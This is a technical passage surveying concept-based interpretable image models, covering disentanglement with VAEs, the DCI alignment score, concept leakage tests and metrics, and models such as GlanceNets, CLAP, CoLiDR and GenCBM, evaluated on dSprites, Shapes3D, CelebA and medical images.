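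The experiments used subsets of dSprites and Shapes3D. Keeping every second position and every fifth rotation left 36,864 dSprites images, and a similar reduction left 14,000 Shapes3D images.

The first experiment measured how many labels the bottleneck model and the VAE needed. Both needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before their average concept accuracy passed 60%. That is at most about 14,700 images for dSprites and 5,600 for Shapes3D. Guessing would score about 15% and 21% respectively, so 60% is well above chance but far from reliable. The score is also strict, since placing a heart one step too far to the right counts as an error. Overall, the bottleneck model needed somewhat fewer labels than the VAE, probably because it is trained directly for concept accuracy.

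Locatello and colleagues had proved that the factor definition requires extra information, and this result indicates how much. Pairs of images, which were meant to be easier to obtain than labels, saved no effort here. The vocabulary definition is harder to satisfy, because the labels would have to come from the person who will read the explanation, and few people would label thousands of images. The task definition avoids the need for extra information only if a network trained on task labels alone already contains the right concepts.

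The second experiment tested this for concept extraction, with only 500 labelled images. On dSprites, the original networks had learned one of three tasks:

1. Name the shape.
2. Say whether the shape is a heart.
3. Say whether exactly one of two things is true: the shape is a heart, or the object has one of the three largest sizes.

The correct answer to the first question carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits about the shape, and the answer to the second carries 0.92 bits. The answer to the third carries none by itself, because half of all objects are large, so a yes leaves the chance of a heart at one in three. A network still has to recognise hearts to answer the third question, but it doesn't have to tell squares from ellipses.

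The extracted models predicted the task label accurately in all three cases, but their concept accuracy fell as the label depended less on the exact concept values. The task definition would lead us to expect this, since the network kept the information it needed for its task and the rest became hard to recover. Johnston and Fusi later found the same in networks trained on a single task. These results suggest that generative factors are hard to recover from a classifier trained for another purpose. However, low accuracy could also mean that the information was present in a form too complicated for the concept classifier to learn from 500 labels.

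Kazhdan and colleagues then looked at visual prominence, calling a concept loud if changing its value changes the image a lot. They made two versions of dSprites with the same concepts and the same number of values for each. In one, the object's possible positions were ten steps apart, and in the other they were next to each other. When the positions were far apart, the VAE became much worse at the other three concepts (shape, scale and rotation). The bottleneck model was far less sensitive to the spacing.

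In a variant with coloured shapes, every object was either green or a second colour. The second colour was purple, blue or turquoise, at distances from green of 1.73, 1.41 and 0.85 in RGB space. How well the models learned the colour concept depended heavily on the second colour.

The cause is the VAE's training objective, which rewards it for reconstructing pixels. The same objective made the VAE learn position first in the experiment by Burgess and colleagues. How many pixels a factor changes doesn't affect whether it is a factor, so this result doesn't count against the factor definition itself. But a common tool for finding factors can miss one that matters, since a small lesion in a scan may decide the diagnosis and still change very few pixels. Bottleneck models largely avoid this problem because each concept has its own term in the training loss, however few pixels it affects.

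### GlanceNets and the DCI score

A year later, in the work that introduced GlanceNets, Marconato and colleagues combined the two approaches. A GlanceNet is a VAE with a classifier attached. Its encoder turns an image x into a code m, part of which, m_c, is meant to be readable. The classifier computes the answer y from a weighted sum of the coordinates in m_c and sees nothing else. The decoder rebuilds the image from the whole code, so factors that people cannot name have a place to go. Training maximises

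E[log p(x|m) + log p(y|m_c)] − β · KL(q(m|x) ‖ p(m|y)) − γ · ℓ_concept.

The first two terms reward good reconstructions and correct answers. The third works as in a β-VAE, except that the prior p(m|y) has a separate bell-shaped cluster for each class, centred on a point called the class prototype. The last term, weighted by γ, penalises wrong concept values on images that have concept labels.

After training, a further step rejects an image as unfamiliar if its code lies too far from every prototype or if the decoder reconstructs it too poorly. Marconato and colleagues set each limit so that 95% of the training images would pass it, so at least 90% pass both.

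To measure concept alignment, the match in which each coordinate follows a single factor in a simple, order-preserving way, they adapted a score called DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). A linear regression predicts every true factor from the code. Let bⱼᵢ be the size of the weight that coordinate j receives in predicting factor i, and let b̄ⱼᵢ be that weight as a share of all the weights of coordinate j. With n factors, the spread of coordinate j is the entropy

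Hⱼ = −Σᵢ b̄ⱼᵢ logₙ b̄ⱼᵢ.

It is 0 if the coordinate helps to predict only one factor and 1 if it helps equally with all of them. The alignment score is

1 − Σⱼ ρⱼHⱼ,

where ρⱼ is the share of all the weights in the regression that belong to coordinate j.

Suppose the factors are size and brightness. If one coordinate has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for them and the other has 0 and 1, the entropies are 0.72 and 0, and the score is 0.64. The code that rotates size and brightness by 45 degrees scores 0 because each coordinate has equal weights for both factors, even though the regression recovers both perfectly. By the impossibility theorem, images alone cannot rule out this kind of mixing. The score can detect it, but only because someone supplies the true factors.

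A second number, explicitness, measures how well the regression fits. It equals 1 − 6 · MSE, where MSE is the mean squared error for factors scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a factor's values are evenly spread, always predicting the average gives an error of about 1/12, so even a code with no information scores about 0.5. A coordinate that stores only an object's distance from the centre would do no better at predicting its horizontal position.

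Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with bottleneck models that had the same encoder. They used dSprites, CelebA and MPI3D, which contains pictures of objects held by a robot arm, and gave the models concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training images. GlanceNets had higher alignment in 13 of the 15 settings and similar task accuracy in 14. The gap in alignment reached 15 percentage points on dSprites and was at least 8 on MPI3D. The exceptions were on CelebA with few labels. On CelebA, the two models predicted the concepts about equally well, so concept accuracy would not have shown the difference in alignment.

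Both kinds of model aligned well on dSprites with labels for 1% of the training images. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 40% in the earlier comparison, because the full dataset is much larger and 1% of its training images is still about 5,900. The models also learned from the task labels of all the other images, and the alignment score doesn't require exact values.

Two details limit what we can conclude about disentanglement from these wins. First, alignment was best with β close to 1, the setting of a plain VAE, so the extra pressure that defines a β-VAE contributed little once concept labels were available. Second, the tasks suited fixed factors because their labels were derived from those factors. On dSprites, the label depended on which side of a flat boundary the continuous factors fell, and on the other two datasets it came from grouping images with similar factor values. The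 comparison shows that a GlanceNet recovers given factors more cleanly than a bottleneck model does, but it does not test whether those factors make better explanations than concepts built for the task.

### Two tests of concept leakage

The other problem GlanceNets were meant to solve was concept leakage, in which a learned concept carries information about something it is not supposed to describe. Marconato and colleagues tested for leakage by training models on images in which some factors varied and others stayed fixed. They then let the fixed factors vary and checked whether the concepts already learned carried information about them.

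In the first test, which repeats an experiment from 2021, the models saw only handwritten 4s and 5s and learned one concept for each. The researchers froze the encoder, ran the other eight digits through it, and trained a simple linear classifier to tell odd digits from even ones using just those two concepts. Nothing about being a 4 or a 5 should help with a 7. They measured leakage as

2 · |accuracy − ½|,

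which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The bottleneck model leaked about 28%, so the classifier was right about 64% of the time. The GlanceNet leaked about 2%.

The second test used dSprites. Shape, size and rotation varied in training, but every object stayed close to the centre. The new task was to tell whether an object was in the lower left or the upper right. In the bottleneck model, five coordinates meant to describe only shape, size and rotation also revealed the object's position, with leakage of 80%. Leakage in the GlanceNet was close to zero.

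Those low figures depend on the rejection step. When Marconato and colleagues tested GlanceNets without it, leakage was about 30% on the digits and 98% on dSprites, at least slightly worse than for the bottleneck model in both cases. Disentanglement alone therefore did not prevent leakage. The full model did well because it rejected most of the new images as unfamiliar, and the researchers scored each rejected image as a random guess. On the digits it rejected about 85%. If leakage on the other 15% had stayed at 30%, scoring the rest as random guesses would have been enough to lower the total to 4.5%. The codes still separated the two classes, so anyone who read them directly could have told where the object was.

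Refusing to answer is sensible when the input is unlike anything in the training data, but it does not change what the concepts mean. More concept labels would not have helped either, because position never varied in training, so no label could penalise the "size" coordinate for responding to it. In their later work on interpretability, Marconato and colleagues proved that leakage amounts to a lack of disentanglement. The two results are compatible, because the code on dSprites was trained to separate only the three factors that varied, and it mixed them with position as soon as position varied too.

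The coordinates encode information that their names don't describe. An explanation that cites "size" would be misleading if the "size" coordinate had changed because the object was in a corner. Someone who values fixed factors because they can be reused might still welcome a code from which a new question can be answered with 99% accuracy.

### What known factors leave out

Generated images make these tests possible because the factors are known, independent and nameable by construction, and each of those conveniences hides a difficulty.

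The DCI score requires the true value of every factor. On CelebA, Marconato and colleagues had to use annotated attributes instead. They kept only the ten that bottleneck models could learn well, dropped faces with more than one hair colour, and merged the hair types into a single concept before computing the score.

The factors in dSprites and Shapes3D are also independent. When factors are correlated, as wing and head colour often are in birds, a coordinate that mixes them may predict both well. A model's success on dSprites is weak evidence that it could separate correlated factors.

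The program that generates the dSprites images uses variables with everyday names, such as shape and scale. These generative factors therefore coincide with a typical person's vocabulary, so no experiment on these images can favour one of those two definitions of a concept over the other.

Real datasets have different faults. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept-based models. The bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used appeared in 72 of them and CelebA in 21. Both datasets have noisy labels, so when a model fails on such data, it is hard to tell whether the model or the labels are to blame. The researchers also judged that neither dataset offers a clear practical use for correcting a concept.

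### Later findings on leakage

The tests on GlanceNets looked for leakage in unfamiliar images, but more recent work has found it in ordinary ones. Suppose the question is "Is there a heart on the left?" and a unit named "heart" outputs 0.9 for a heart on the left, 0.6 for a heart on the right and 0.1 for anything else. Rounded to yes or no, the output identifies hearts perfectly. But a classifier that answers yes whenever the unit exceeds 0.75 also gets every answer right, with no other information about position. If a user sets the unit to 1 to confirm that a heart on the right is a heart, the classifier's answer wrongly changes to yes.

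Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this directly. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

the extra information that the learned concept ĉᵢ carries about the label compared with the true concept cᵢ, as a share of all the information in the label. In the example, the true concept "heart" carries 0.32 of the label's 0.65 bits and the unit carries all of them, so the score is 0.51. A companion score measures extra information that learned concepts carry about each other.

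On a Shapes3D task, Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models that differed only in how heavily training penalised concept errors. Both predicted the concepts and the task label with an accuracy of 1.000. When the true concept values replaced the predicted ones, one model lost no accuracy, while the other lost 67 percentage points. The new scores distinguished the two models, as they did for a similar pair on dSprites. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, varied too much from run to run to distinguish them. It was also well above zero for models that cannot leak by construction because they pass on only rounded concepts.

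Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy models lost when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. The older score did worse on all eight. This validation is somewhat circular, since Parisini and colleagues describe that loss of accuracy as a coarse measure that can miss leakage.

Researchers have not settled on one metric for leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a score that is zero only if the learned concepts are never more informative about the label than the true ones. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate leakage with a trained classifier and find that the stability of the estimate depends on the choice of classifier.

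#### Why models leak

Parisini and colleagues also traced some causes of leakage. It grew when training put little weight on concept errors and when concepts could take graded values although their labels were yes or no. It also grew in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts that the task needed.

Leakage can also arise when the classifier is too simple for the task. The researchers tested models that predict with a weighted sum of their concepts. When no weighted sum of the true concepts could solve the task, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons. Training had distorted the given concepts to fit the task, in effect turning them into task-relative concepts with the old names. A designer who insists on fixed factors therefore needs a classifier flexible enough to combine them, or training may build the combinations into the concepts themselves.

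#### Whether leakage is always harmful

Removing all leakage can substantially reduce accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for models trained on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck model designed not to leak identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid with 500 additional units, which could encode any useful information, reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well. Its training penalized wrong answers given when all the predicted concepts were replaced with their true values, and it responded well to corrections.

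Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra units must hold the information about the label that the concepts miss, and the information about each concept must stay in the part that a user changes when correcting it. For a typical species, about 4.3 of the five largest weights in the hybrid were the same as in the model without leakage, nearly as many as were shared between two copies of the model without leakage. He infers that the hybrid uses concepts in much the same way. But the hybrid's advantage of 26 percentage points must come from information outside the 22 concepts, so for many birds the named concepts cannot be the whole reason for the answer. He accepts that such explanations are partial, but argues that a model without leakage explains no more and is much less accurate.

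Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that the two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. A model can satisfy the second exactly and the first as closely as one likes, and correcting a concept can still increase the error by any amount. The classifier learns to use the extra units together with the model's own concept predictions, including its mistakes, so correcting only the concepts can give it a combination it has never seen.

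Users rarely check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues also corrected concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, on bird photographs with 50 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty made the models slightly better with every concept corrected than with none corrected. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some point rose above its level with no corrections. A second penalty, on any single correction that makes the answer worse, reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% and the worst increase in error by 93%, with almost no change in accuracy.

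#### Robots with known rules

Skirzyński and colleagues returned to generated images but built the flaws of real data into them. They drew 7,680 cartoon robots and assigned each to one of two types using a rule about its body parts. An ordinary network without concepts classified robots with 88% accuracy.

Some of their models learned from concept labels that the image-text model CLIP assigned automatically. Correcting every concept to its true value lowered one bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, the researchers rounded each model's concept scores to yes or no. Rounding didn't change which concepts each model predicted as present, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the models had been relying on information in the exact scores.

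Another comparison in the same study tests almost directly how fine-grained concepts should be. The robots' feet came in ten designs, five pointy and five flat, and the rule depended only on whether the feet were pointy. The training images contained six of the designs. One bottleneck model learned the concept used in the rule, pointy or flat, while another learned the six designs as separate concepts, as an annotator might list them. With every concept corrected, the first model classified 92.0% of the test robots correctly and the second 85.7%, less than the network without concepts. The second model did worst on robots with unfamiliar feet, at 77%, because none of its six foot concepts applied to them.

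The individual designs are closer to the generative factors, since they determine what the program draws, while "pointy" groups them in the way the task requires. Of the two, only the task-relative concept carried over to new cases here. A list of all ten designs would have contained the same information, but nobody could have compiled it from the training images. The result also depends on knowing the rule, since an annotator who did not know that pointed feet mattered would have had no reason to prefer that grouping.

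## Models that build task concepts out of generative factors

In the robot experiment, someone who knew the rule had to sort ten foot designs into pointy and flat. A model might instead learn the generative factors and use the task to select or combine them. *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) uses a model called CLAP to select the factors that depend on the task label. *CoLiDR*, by Sinha and colleagues, adds factors together to match concepts that people have labelled. Their structural causal model of the same year keeps the factors fixed and combines them into new concepts for each task. All three models use a VAE, but they need different labels and respond differently to a new task.

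| Model | Labels needed besides the task label | What the concepts are | What a new task changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | None | Factors that depend on the task label | Which factors count as concepts |
| CoLiDR | Concept labels | Sums of factors that match human labels | Mainly the weights of the concepts |
| Structural causal model | Factor labels | Combinations of factors fitted to the task | The concepts and their weights |

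### CLAP: factors that depend on the label

The main example of Taeb and colleagues is a hospital that wants to classify diseases from chest x-rays and show doctors the reasons. They divide the factors behind an x-ray into two groups. Core factors, such as the shapes of the heart and lungs, change with the disease, and these are the concepts. Style factors, such as the patient's build or the type of scanner, have nothing to do with the disease. With y for the disease label, z_c for the core factors and z_s for the style factors, the model is

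z_c | y ~ N(μ_y, D_y), z_s ~ N(μ, G), x = f(z_c, z_s) + noise.

N(μ, G) is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance G. The matrix D_y is diagonal, so the core factors vary independently among patients with the same disease. The label causes the factors, because a disease changes the shape of the lungs.

Under these assumptions, an ordinary VAE with a classifier attached can predict the label well but may still mix the core factors, because a linear classifier works equally well on any invertible linear mixture of them. An encoder that receives the label along with the image can separate the factors, but it can't be used for prediction because it needs the label as an input. CLAP therefore trains both encoders with one shared decoder, which pushes them towards the same code. After training, it uses only the encoder that doesn't need labels. A penalty on the number of active coordinates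 removes surplus ones, so users don't need to know the number of concepts in advance. Taeb and colleagues allowed 10 core and 20 style coordinates in every experiment.

#### How labels can separate the factors

Suppose heart shape z₁ and lung shape z₂ both have variance 1 in healthy patients, and variances of 2 and 3 in ill ones. The blends (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2 are uncorrelated in healthy patients, but in ill patients their covariance is (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, which violates the assumption that core factors are independent given the label. If both variances rose to 2, the covariance would stay at zero, and the blends would fit the data as well as the factors do. Taeb and colleagues therefore assume that the variance of every core factor changes between some pair of labels, each by a different ratio. Different averages alone would not be enough, because averages don't affect the covariance.

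Their theorem states that, with unlimited data and some further conditions, CLAP recovers the core factors up to order and scale and predicts the label as well as possible. The proof has a gap because one step relies on the false claim that every continuous one-to-one map between normal distributions is linear. For example, rotating each point in a round normal distribution about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre preserves the distribution but turns straight lines into spirals. A similar twist along ellipses can preserve two normal distributions at once, so two label values are not enough to rule out every code that bends the factors in this way. Taeb and colleagues describe an earlier theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues as requiring at least twice as many label values as factors.

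The theorem also assumes that CLAP can use the best possible classifier. If variances differ between labels, the best prediction depends on the squares of the core factors, but the experiments use a linear classifier. The formal guarantee is therefore weaker than it appears, and the case for CLAP depends largely on its experiments.

#### Results on generated images and x-rays

Taeb and colleagues tested CLAP on Shapes3D, MPI3D and a third dataset with known factors. For each dataset, they chose two or three factors as the concepts, computed several yes/no labels from them, and trained CLAP on only the images and labels. Accuracy exceeded 0.99 on all three. To find out what a coordinate meant, a person changed it step by step and looked at the decoded images. Each important coordinate changed one factor, such as size or colour. The researchers judged this by eye, so CLAP has no alignment score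 to compare with that of GlanceNets. They also chose the training settings by looking at such images.

Without the second encoder, the model still predicted the labels, but single coordinates changed several factors at once. Recovery also became worse when the model had only one label to learn from. This may be because CLAP requires the factors to be independent given the label. Suppose the only label answers the question "Is there a heart on the left?" Among images for which the answer is no, every heart is on the right, so shape and position are not independent. With separate labels for "heart" and "left", they would be independent within each combination of answers. This is consistent with the finding that networks recover factors better when they train on several questions.

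On real chest x-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP had an accuracy of 0.903, compared with 0.898 for CCVAE, an earlier VAE that also learns from labels. One CLAP coordinate changed the shape of the heart and another changed the shape of the lungs, while in CCVAE the two shapes changed together. CLAP also gave lung shape more weight in predicting infiltration (dense material collecting in the lungs) than in predicting atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). These results are medically plausible, but they can't confirm that CLAP found the true factors behind the x-rays, because nobody knows what those factors are.

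If the hospital asked about broken ribs instead, the shape of the ribs might become a core factor and the shape of the lungs a style factor. The task then changes which factors are concepts, but CLAP only selects among the factors and never merges two of them into a new concept.

### CoLiDR: human concepts as sums of factors

CoLiDR starts with concepts that people have labelled, such as "wavy hair", and represents each one as a combination of factors. A β-VAE learns the factors without labels for them. Given the impossibility theorem, only the concept labels and the model's built-in preferences can then connect its coordinates to the true factors. CoLiDR passes each coordinate zⱼ through its own small network aⱼ and adds up the results:

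cᵢ = bᵢ + Fᵢ₁ · a₁(z₁) + … + Fᵢₖ · aₖ(zₖ).

Here cᵢ is the score for concept i, k is the number of coordinates, and the constant bᵢ and weights F are learned. Each term depends on one coordinate, so an analyst can see how much each coordinate contributed to the score.

This simplicity also limits which concepts CoLiDR can represent. As with other weighted sums of shape and position, a threshold on the score can identify "a heart on the left" but not "a heart on the left or another shape on the right". All concepts share the same networks aⱼ, so a single coordinate for horizontal position can't be used for both "on the left" and "near the centre", which need it transformed in different ways.

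A second module works in the opposite direction and rebuilds the code from the concepts. Writing z′ for the transformed coordinates aⱼ(zⱼ) and ẑ for the rebuilt code, training minimises

−ELBO + λ₁ · L_concept + λ₂ · L_task + λ₃ · ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ₄ · ‖z′‖₁.

The ELBO is the quantity that a β-VAE maximises. The next two terms penalise wrong concepts and wrong answers, and the fourth penalises errors in rebuilding the code. The last is the sum of the absolute values of z′, which pushes unimportant coordinates towards zero.

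The labelled concepts cannot hold everything in the code, so CoLiDR adds concepts without labels. For CelebA, it adds 492 to the 20 labelled concepts to match the code's 512 coordinates. The classifier receives only the labelled concepts. The unlabelled ones make it possible to rebuild the code, but they also make accurate rebuilding weak evidence that the labelled concepts combine the right factors.

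In CoLiDR, the task has little influence on what the concepts mean. On CelebA, Sinha and colleagues weighted concept errors at 10 and task errors at 0.08. If the same concepts were sufficient for a new task, CoLiDR would mainly need new classifier weights. It is therefore closer to the vocabulary definition than to the task definition, although annotators supply the vocabulary.

#### Accuracy on four datasets

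Sinha and colleagues compared CoLiDR with a bottleneck model and with GlanceNets, which they ran without the step that rejects unfamiliar images. The dSprites and Shapes3D tasks were yes/no questions about two factors. The CelebA task was to assign each face to one of ten clusters. The fourth dataset, Animals with Attributes 2 (AWA2), has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and the models used 30 of its 85 attributes as concepts. In the table, concept error is the typical size of the error for dSprites and Shapes3D, and the share of concept values that were wrong for CelebA and AWA2.

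| Dataset | Accuracy: bottleneck | Accuracy: GlanceNet | Accuracy: CoLiDR | Concept error: bottleneck | Concept error: GlanceNet | Concept error: CoLiDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.069 |
| Shapes3D | 0.913 | 0.915 | 0.916 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| CelebA | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.828 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| AWA2 | 0.531 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

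CoLiDR matched the bottleneck model on CelebA and was one percentage point behind on the animal dataset. Most of the differences in accuracy are too small to rank the models, especially as the published results do not show how much accuracy varied between training runs. The results do suggest that representing concepts as sums of factors does not reduce accuracy much. Leaving out the penalty on rebuilding the code lowered accuracy by 0.005 to 0.009 on each dataset.

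Sinha and colleagues report that the VAE did not effectively disentangle the animal photographs in AWA2. These are harder than the faces in CelebA, which are centred, so an eye or a mouth is always in about the same place. AWA2 has less than a fifth as many images as CelebA, and its photographs are neither centred nor cropped. Their backgrounds also vary widely, and a VAE has to reproduce them whatever the concepts are. The bottleneck model has no such constraint, which makes it more flexible but also, Sinha and colleagues argue, more likely to learn spurious correlations.

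The training settings also give little reason to assume that the coordinates learned from photographs are independent factors. Sinha and colleagues set β, the weight on the term that encourages independent coordinates, to 0.025 for Shapes3D, 0.000025 for CelebA and 0.00001 for AWA2. The effect of β depends on how a program scales the reconstruction error, so these values are hard to compare with those in other work. Within this study, though, the weight was 1,000 times smaller for the faces in CelebA than for the generated scenes in Shapes3D, and 2,500 times smaller for the animals in AWA2.

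#### Heatmaps in the right place

Sinha and colleagues tested whether CelebA concepts depended on the right part of a face by comparing heatmaps from each model with reference regions. They measured overlap as the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For CoLiDR, they used only the two coordinates that contributed most to a concept. CoLiDR's average overlap was 0.63, compared with 0.24 for the bottleneck model. On concepts that are easy to see, such as a moustache, the figures were 0.74 and 0.31.

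The gap is large, but the two sets of results are not entirely comparable, because one uses heatmaps for selected coordinates and the other uses heatmaps for whole concepts. The comparison also covers only concepts that the models predicted correctly. Heatmaps also show only where a concept is, not what it means. "Black hair" and "wavy hair" occupy the same pixels, so a coordinate that mixed colour and texture could produce a perfect heatmap for both.

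Sinha and colleagues also corrected concepts in images that CoLiDR had misclassified. Correcting more concepts made more of the answers right, and corrections worked better on datasets with fewer concepts. These results support using concepts to find and fix errors, but they don't test whether the underlying factors are the right ones.

### A causal model with new concepts for each task

The structural causal model of Sinha and colleagues comes closest to the task definition. It computes an answer in three steps:

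1. A VAE encodes the image as a code z for the generative factors.
2. Each concept multiplies every factor by a weight and applies a function to the result: cᵢ = hᵢ(Aᵢ ∘ z) + εᵢ. The list of weights Aᵢ is one column of the matrix A, the symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, and εᵢ is noise.
3. The model computes the probability of yes as σ(w₀ + w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ), where σ is the sigmoid function and the weights w form the list W.

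For the task "heart on the left", the concept with the largest weight in W drew mainly on shape and horizontal position. When the task was to find a large heart in the top half, a different concept had the largest weight, and it drew mainly on shape, scale and vertical position.

#### The training objective

Let u stand for the labels of the generative factors. Training minimises

−ELBO + α · l_u + δ · l_clf + γ · l_diversity,

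with

ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − β₁ · KL(q(ε|x, u) ‖ p(ε)) − β₂ · KL(q(z, c|x, u) ‖ p(z, c|u)).

The terms have different purposes:

- The first term of the ELBO rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the noise close to a standard normal distribution, and the third keeps the factors and concepts close to the distribution expected for the labels u.
- The factor term, l_u, maps the concepts back through the inverse of A and penalises differences from the labelled factors.
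- The classification term, l_clf, penalises wrong answers to the task.
- The diversity term, l_diversity, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A.

Sinha and colleagues say that the diversity term stops one concept from dominating, and it does favour spreading weight out. Two entries of 0.5 give a value of 0.71, whereas entries of 1 and 0 give a value of 1. The term is also meant to keep edges from having zero weight, but it can't do this alone, because a matrix of zeros has the lowest value of all. Sinha and colleagues also divide A by its largest entry and limit all entries to the range from −1 to 1.

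Training lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the data. A and W stayed fixed for the first ten so that the VAE could learn the factors before forming concepts.

#### Finding the relevant factors

Sinha and colleagues made 9 yes/no tasks from dSprites and 12 from Shapes3D. Each task combined two or three conditions, and the answer was yes only if all of them held. The dSprites tasks included finding ellipses on the right and squares at the bottom. After training, the researchers took the concept with the largest weight in W and checked whether the largest entries in its column of A belonged to the relevant factors. The table shows the share of relevant factors they recovered.

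| How A was obtained | dSprites, two factors | dSprites, three factors | Shapes3D, two factors | Shapes3D, three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training without constraints | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| With rescaling and limits | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| With the diversity term as well | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Set from the known factors | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The constraints clearly helped. Choosing two of six factors at random would find a third of the relevant ones on average, and choosing three would find half. The full model did much better than that on dSprites. On three-factor tasks in Shapes3D, it scored 0.69, a more modest improvement over guessing, while the model without constraints scored below guessing. On Shapes3D, the full model also had a false-positive rate of 0.19 (irrelevant factors it included) and a false-negative rate of 0.28 (relevant factors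 it missed).

The researchers measured the quality of the learned factors with the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which scores how strongly a learned coordinate and a true factor depend on each other, from 0 to 1. On dSprites, the model scored 0.77, a β-VAE with factor labels scored 0.91, and one without labels scored 0.48. On Shapes3D, the scores were 0.67, 0.80 and 0.41. The model also had factor labels, so learning concepts at the same time made the learned factors worse.

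The weight δ on classification errors controls this trade-off. A small δ gave more accurate factors but worse answers, while a large δ gave very high task accuracy but a sharply lower MIC. Reconstructions also lost detail or mixed up colours at some settings.

The model's main idea is that the factors stay fixed while the concepts change with the task, but all its parts are trained together, so the task also changes the learned factors. A designer could avoid this by training the VAE once, freezing it, and fitting only A, h and W to each new task. The answers might then be less accurate, but "shape" would mean the same thing for every task.

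#### What the design leaves untested

The model needs labels for the generative factors, and in its equations the encoder receives those labels along with the image. It therefore can't be applied directly to photographs whose factors nobody knows. For dSprites, GlanceNets use the same labels as concept labels, so the model doesn't remove the need for labelling. Given these labels, one could also find the relevant factors by fitting a simple rule from the labels to the answers. Comparing the model with such a rule would show what the VAE and the matrix add.

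Sinha and colleagues set the number of concepts equal to the number of factors, partly because A is then more likely to have an inverse. They also argue that there can't be more concepts than factors, because the factors fully explain the data. That argument is wrong if concepts are combinations of factors. Shape and horizontal position are two factors, but "heart on the left", "heart on the right" and "square on the left" are three concepts. Setting the numbers equal also forces the model to learn six concepts for a question that may need only one or two, while the others preserve factors that don't affect the answer.

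Calling the entries of A causal also claims more than the experiments show. Inside the model, changing a coordinate of z changes any concept with a nonzero weight on it, because the model computes the concept from that coordinate. The published evaluation looks only at the size of the weights, so it doesn't show whether changing the true factor has the same effect. One could test this on dSprites by replacing an image with one that differs only in position and checking whether the concept changes as A predicts.

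A large entry in the learned matrix A is not enough to show that a factor matters. In a task about rotation and the two positions, colour also had a large weight, although every shape in dSprites is white and so colour cannot explain why the answer differs between two images. The coordinate labelled as colour may have carried other information, or its weight may have had no effect.

The model also has no edges between concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a design that links concepts such as "smoker" and "bronchitis" in a causal graph and predicts each from its direct causes. If a user corrects "smoker", the prediction for "bronchitis" can change too, which is closer to how people reason about such concepts. But the graph has to describe the real causes correctly, and the design does not form new concepts for each question.

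Sinha and colleagues did not test the structural causal model with users. Its concepts are numbered rather than named, so a person has to interpret each one from its weights. A concept that combines shape and horizontal position may be easy to recognise as "heart on the left", but people may not be able to make sense of one that gives moderate weight to five factors. Even if the model recovers the relevant factors well, people may not understand how it combines them.

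### Concepts built on image generators

More recent models replace the VAE with generators that produce sharper images. GenCBM, the model in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses a StyleGAN, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images. Training starts with the generator and an encoder that finds a code from which the generator can rebuild a given image. The code has 14 layers of 512 numbers each, which control everything from overall shape to fine texture. GenCBM computes a short list of features from each layer and predicts each concept from a weighted sum of all these features.

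Fang and colleagues use the generator to show what a concept refers to. They move the code in the direction of a concept by increasing amounts, generate an image at each step, and record which pixels change. Regions that change consistently form the map for that concept. A large change to the code may also alter features that merely occur together with the concept. This check is more direct than reading the weights in a matrix, but it still depends on the generator. If two signs of disease usually appear together in the training images, moving the code toward one may change both in the generated image.

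Fang and colleagues tested GenCBM on 3,611 photographs of skin lesions with seven concepts, and on 224,316 chest x-rays with 14. Its average F₁ score for the concepts was 63% on the skin images, the same as a model trained with annotated regions, and 39% on the x-rays, the same as an ordinary bottleneck model. Features from a StyleGAN worked better than those from a diffusion autoencoder, which rebuilds an image from a code and added noise. The researchers suggest that some information needed for the concepts is in the noise and so missing from the code.

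The GenCBM paper presents precise localisation as the method's main strength, but supports this only with example images. It reports no overlap score, although the skin dataset includes annotated regions that would have allowed one. It also assumes that the StyleGAN code is disentangled, without comparing it with known factors. GenCBM may therefore build concepts on useful generative features without having found the generative factors of the data.

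Experts chose GenCBM's concepts in advance, and the task does not shape them. The model classifies a lesion as melanoma if it predicts at least two of the seven concepts, and an x-ray as abnormal if it predicts at least one of the 14. A new question would need either a new rule over the same concepts or new labels.

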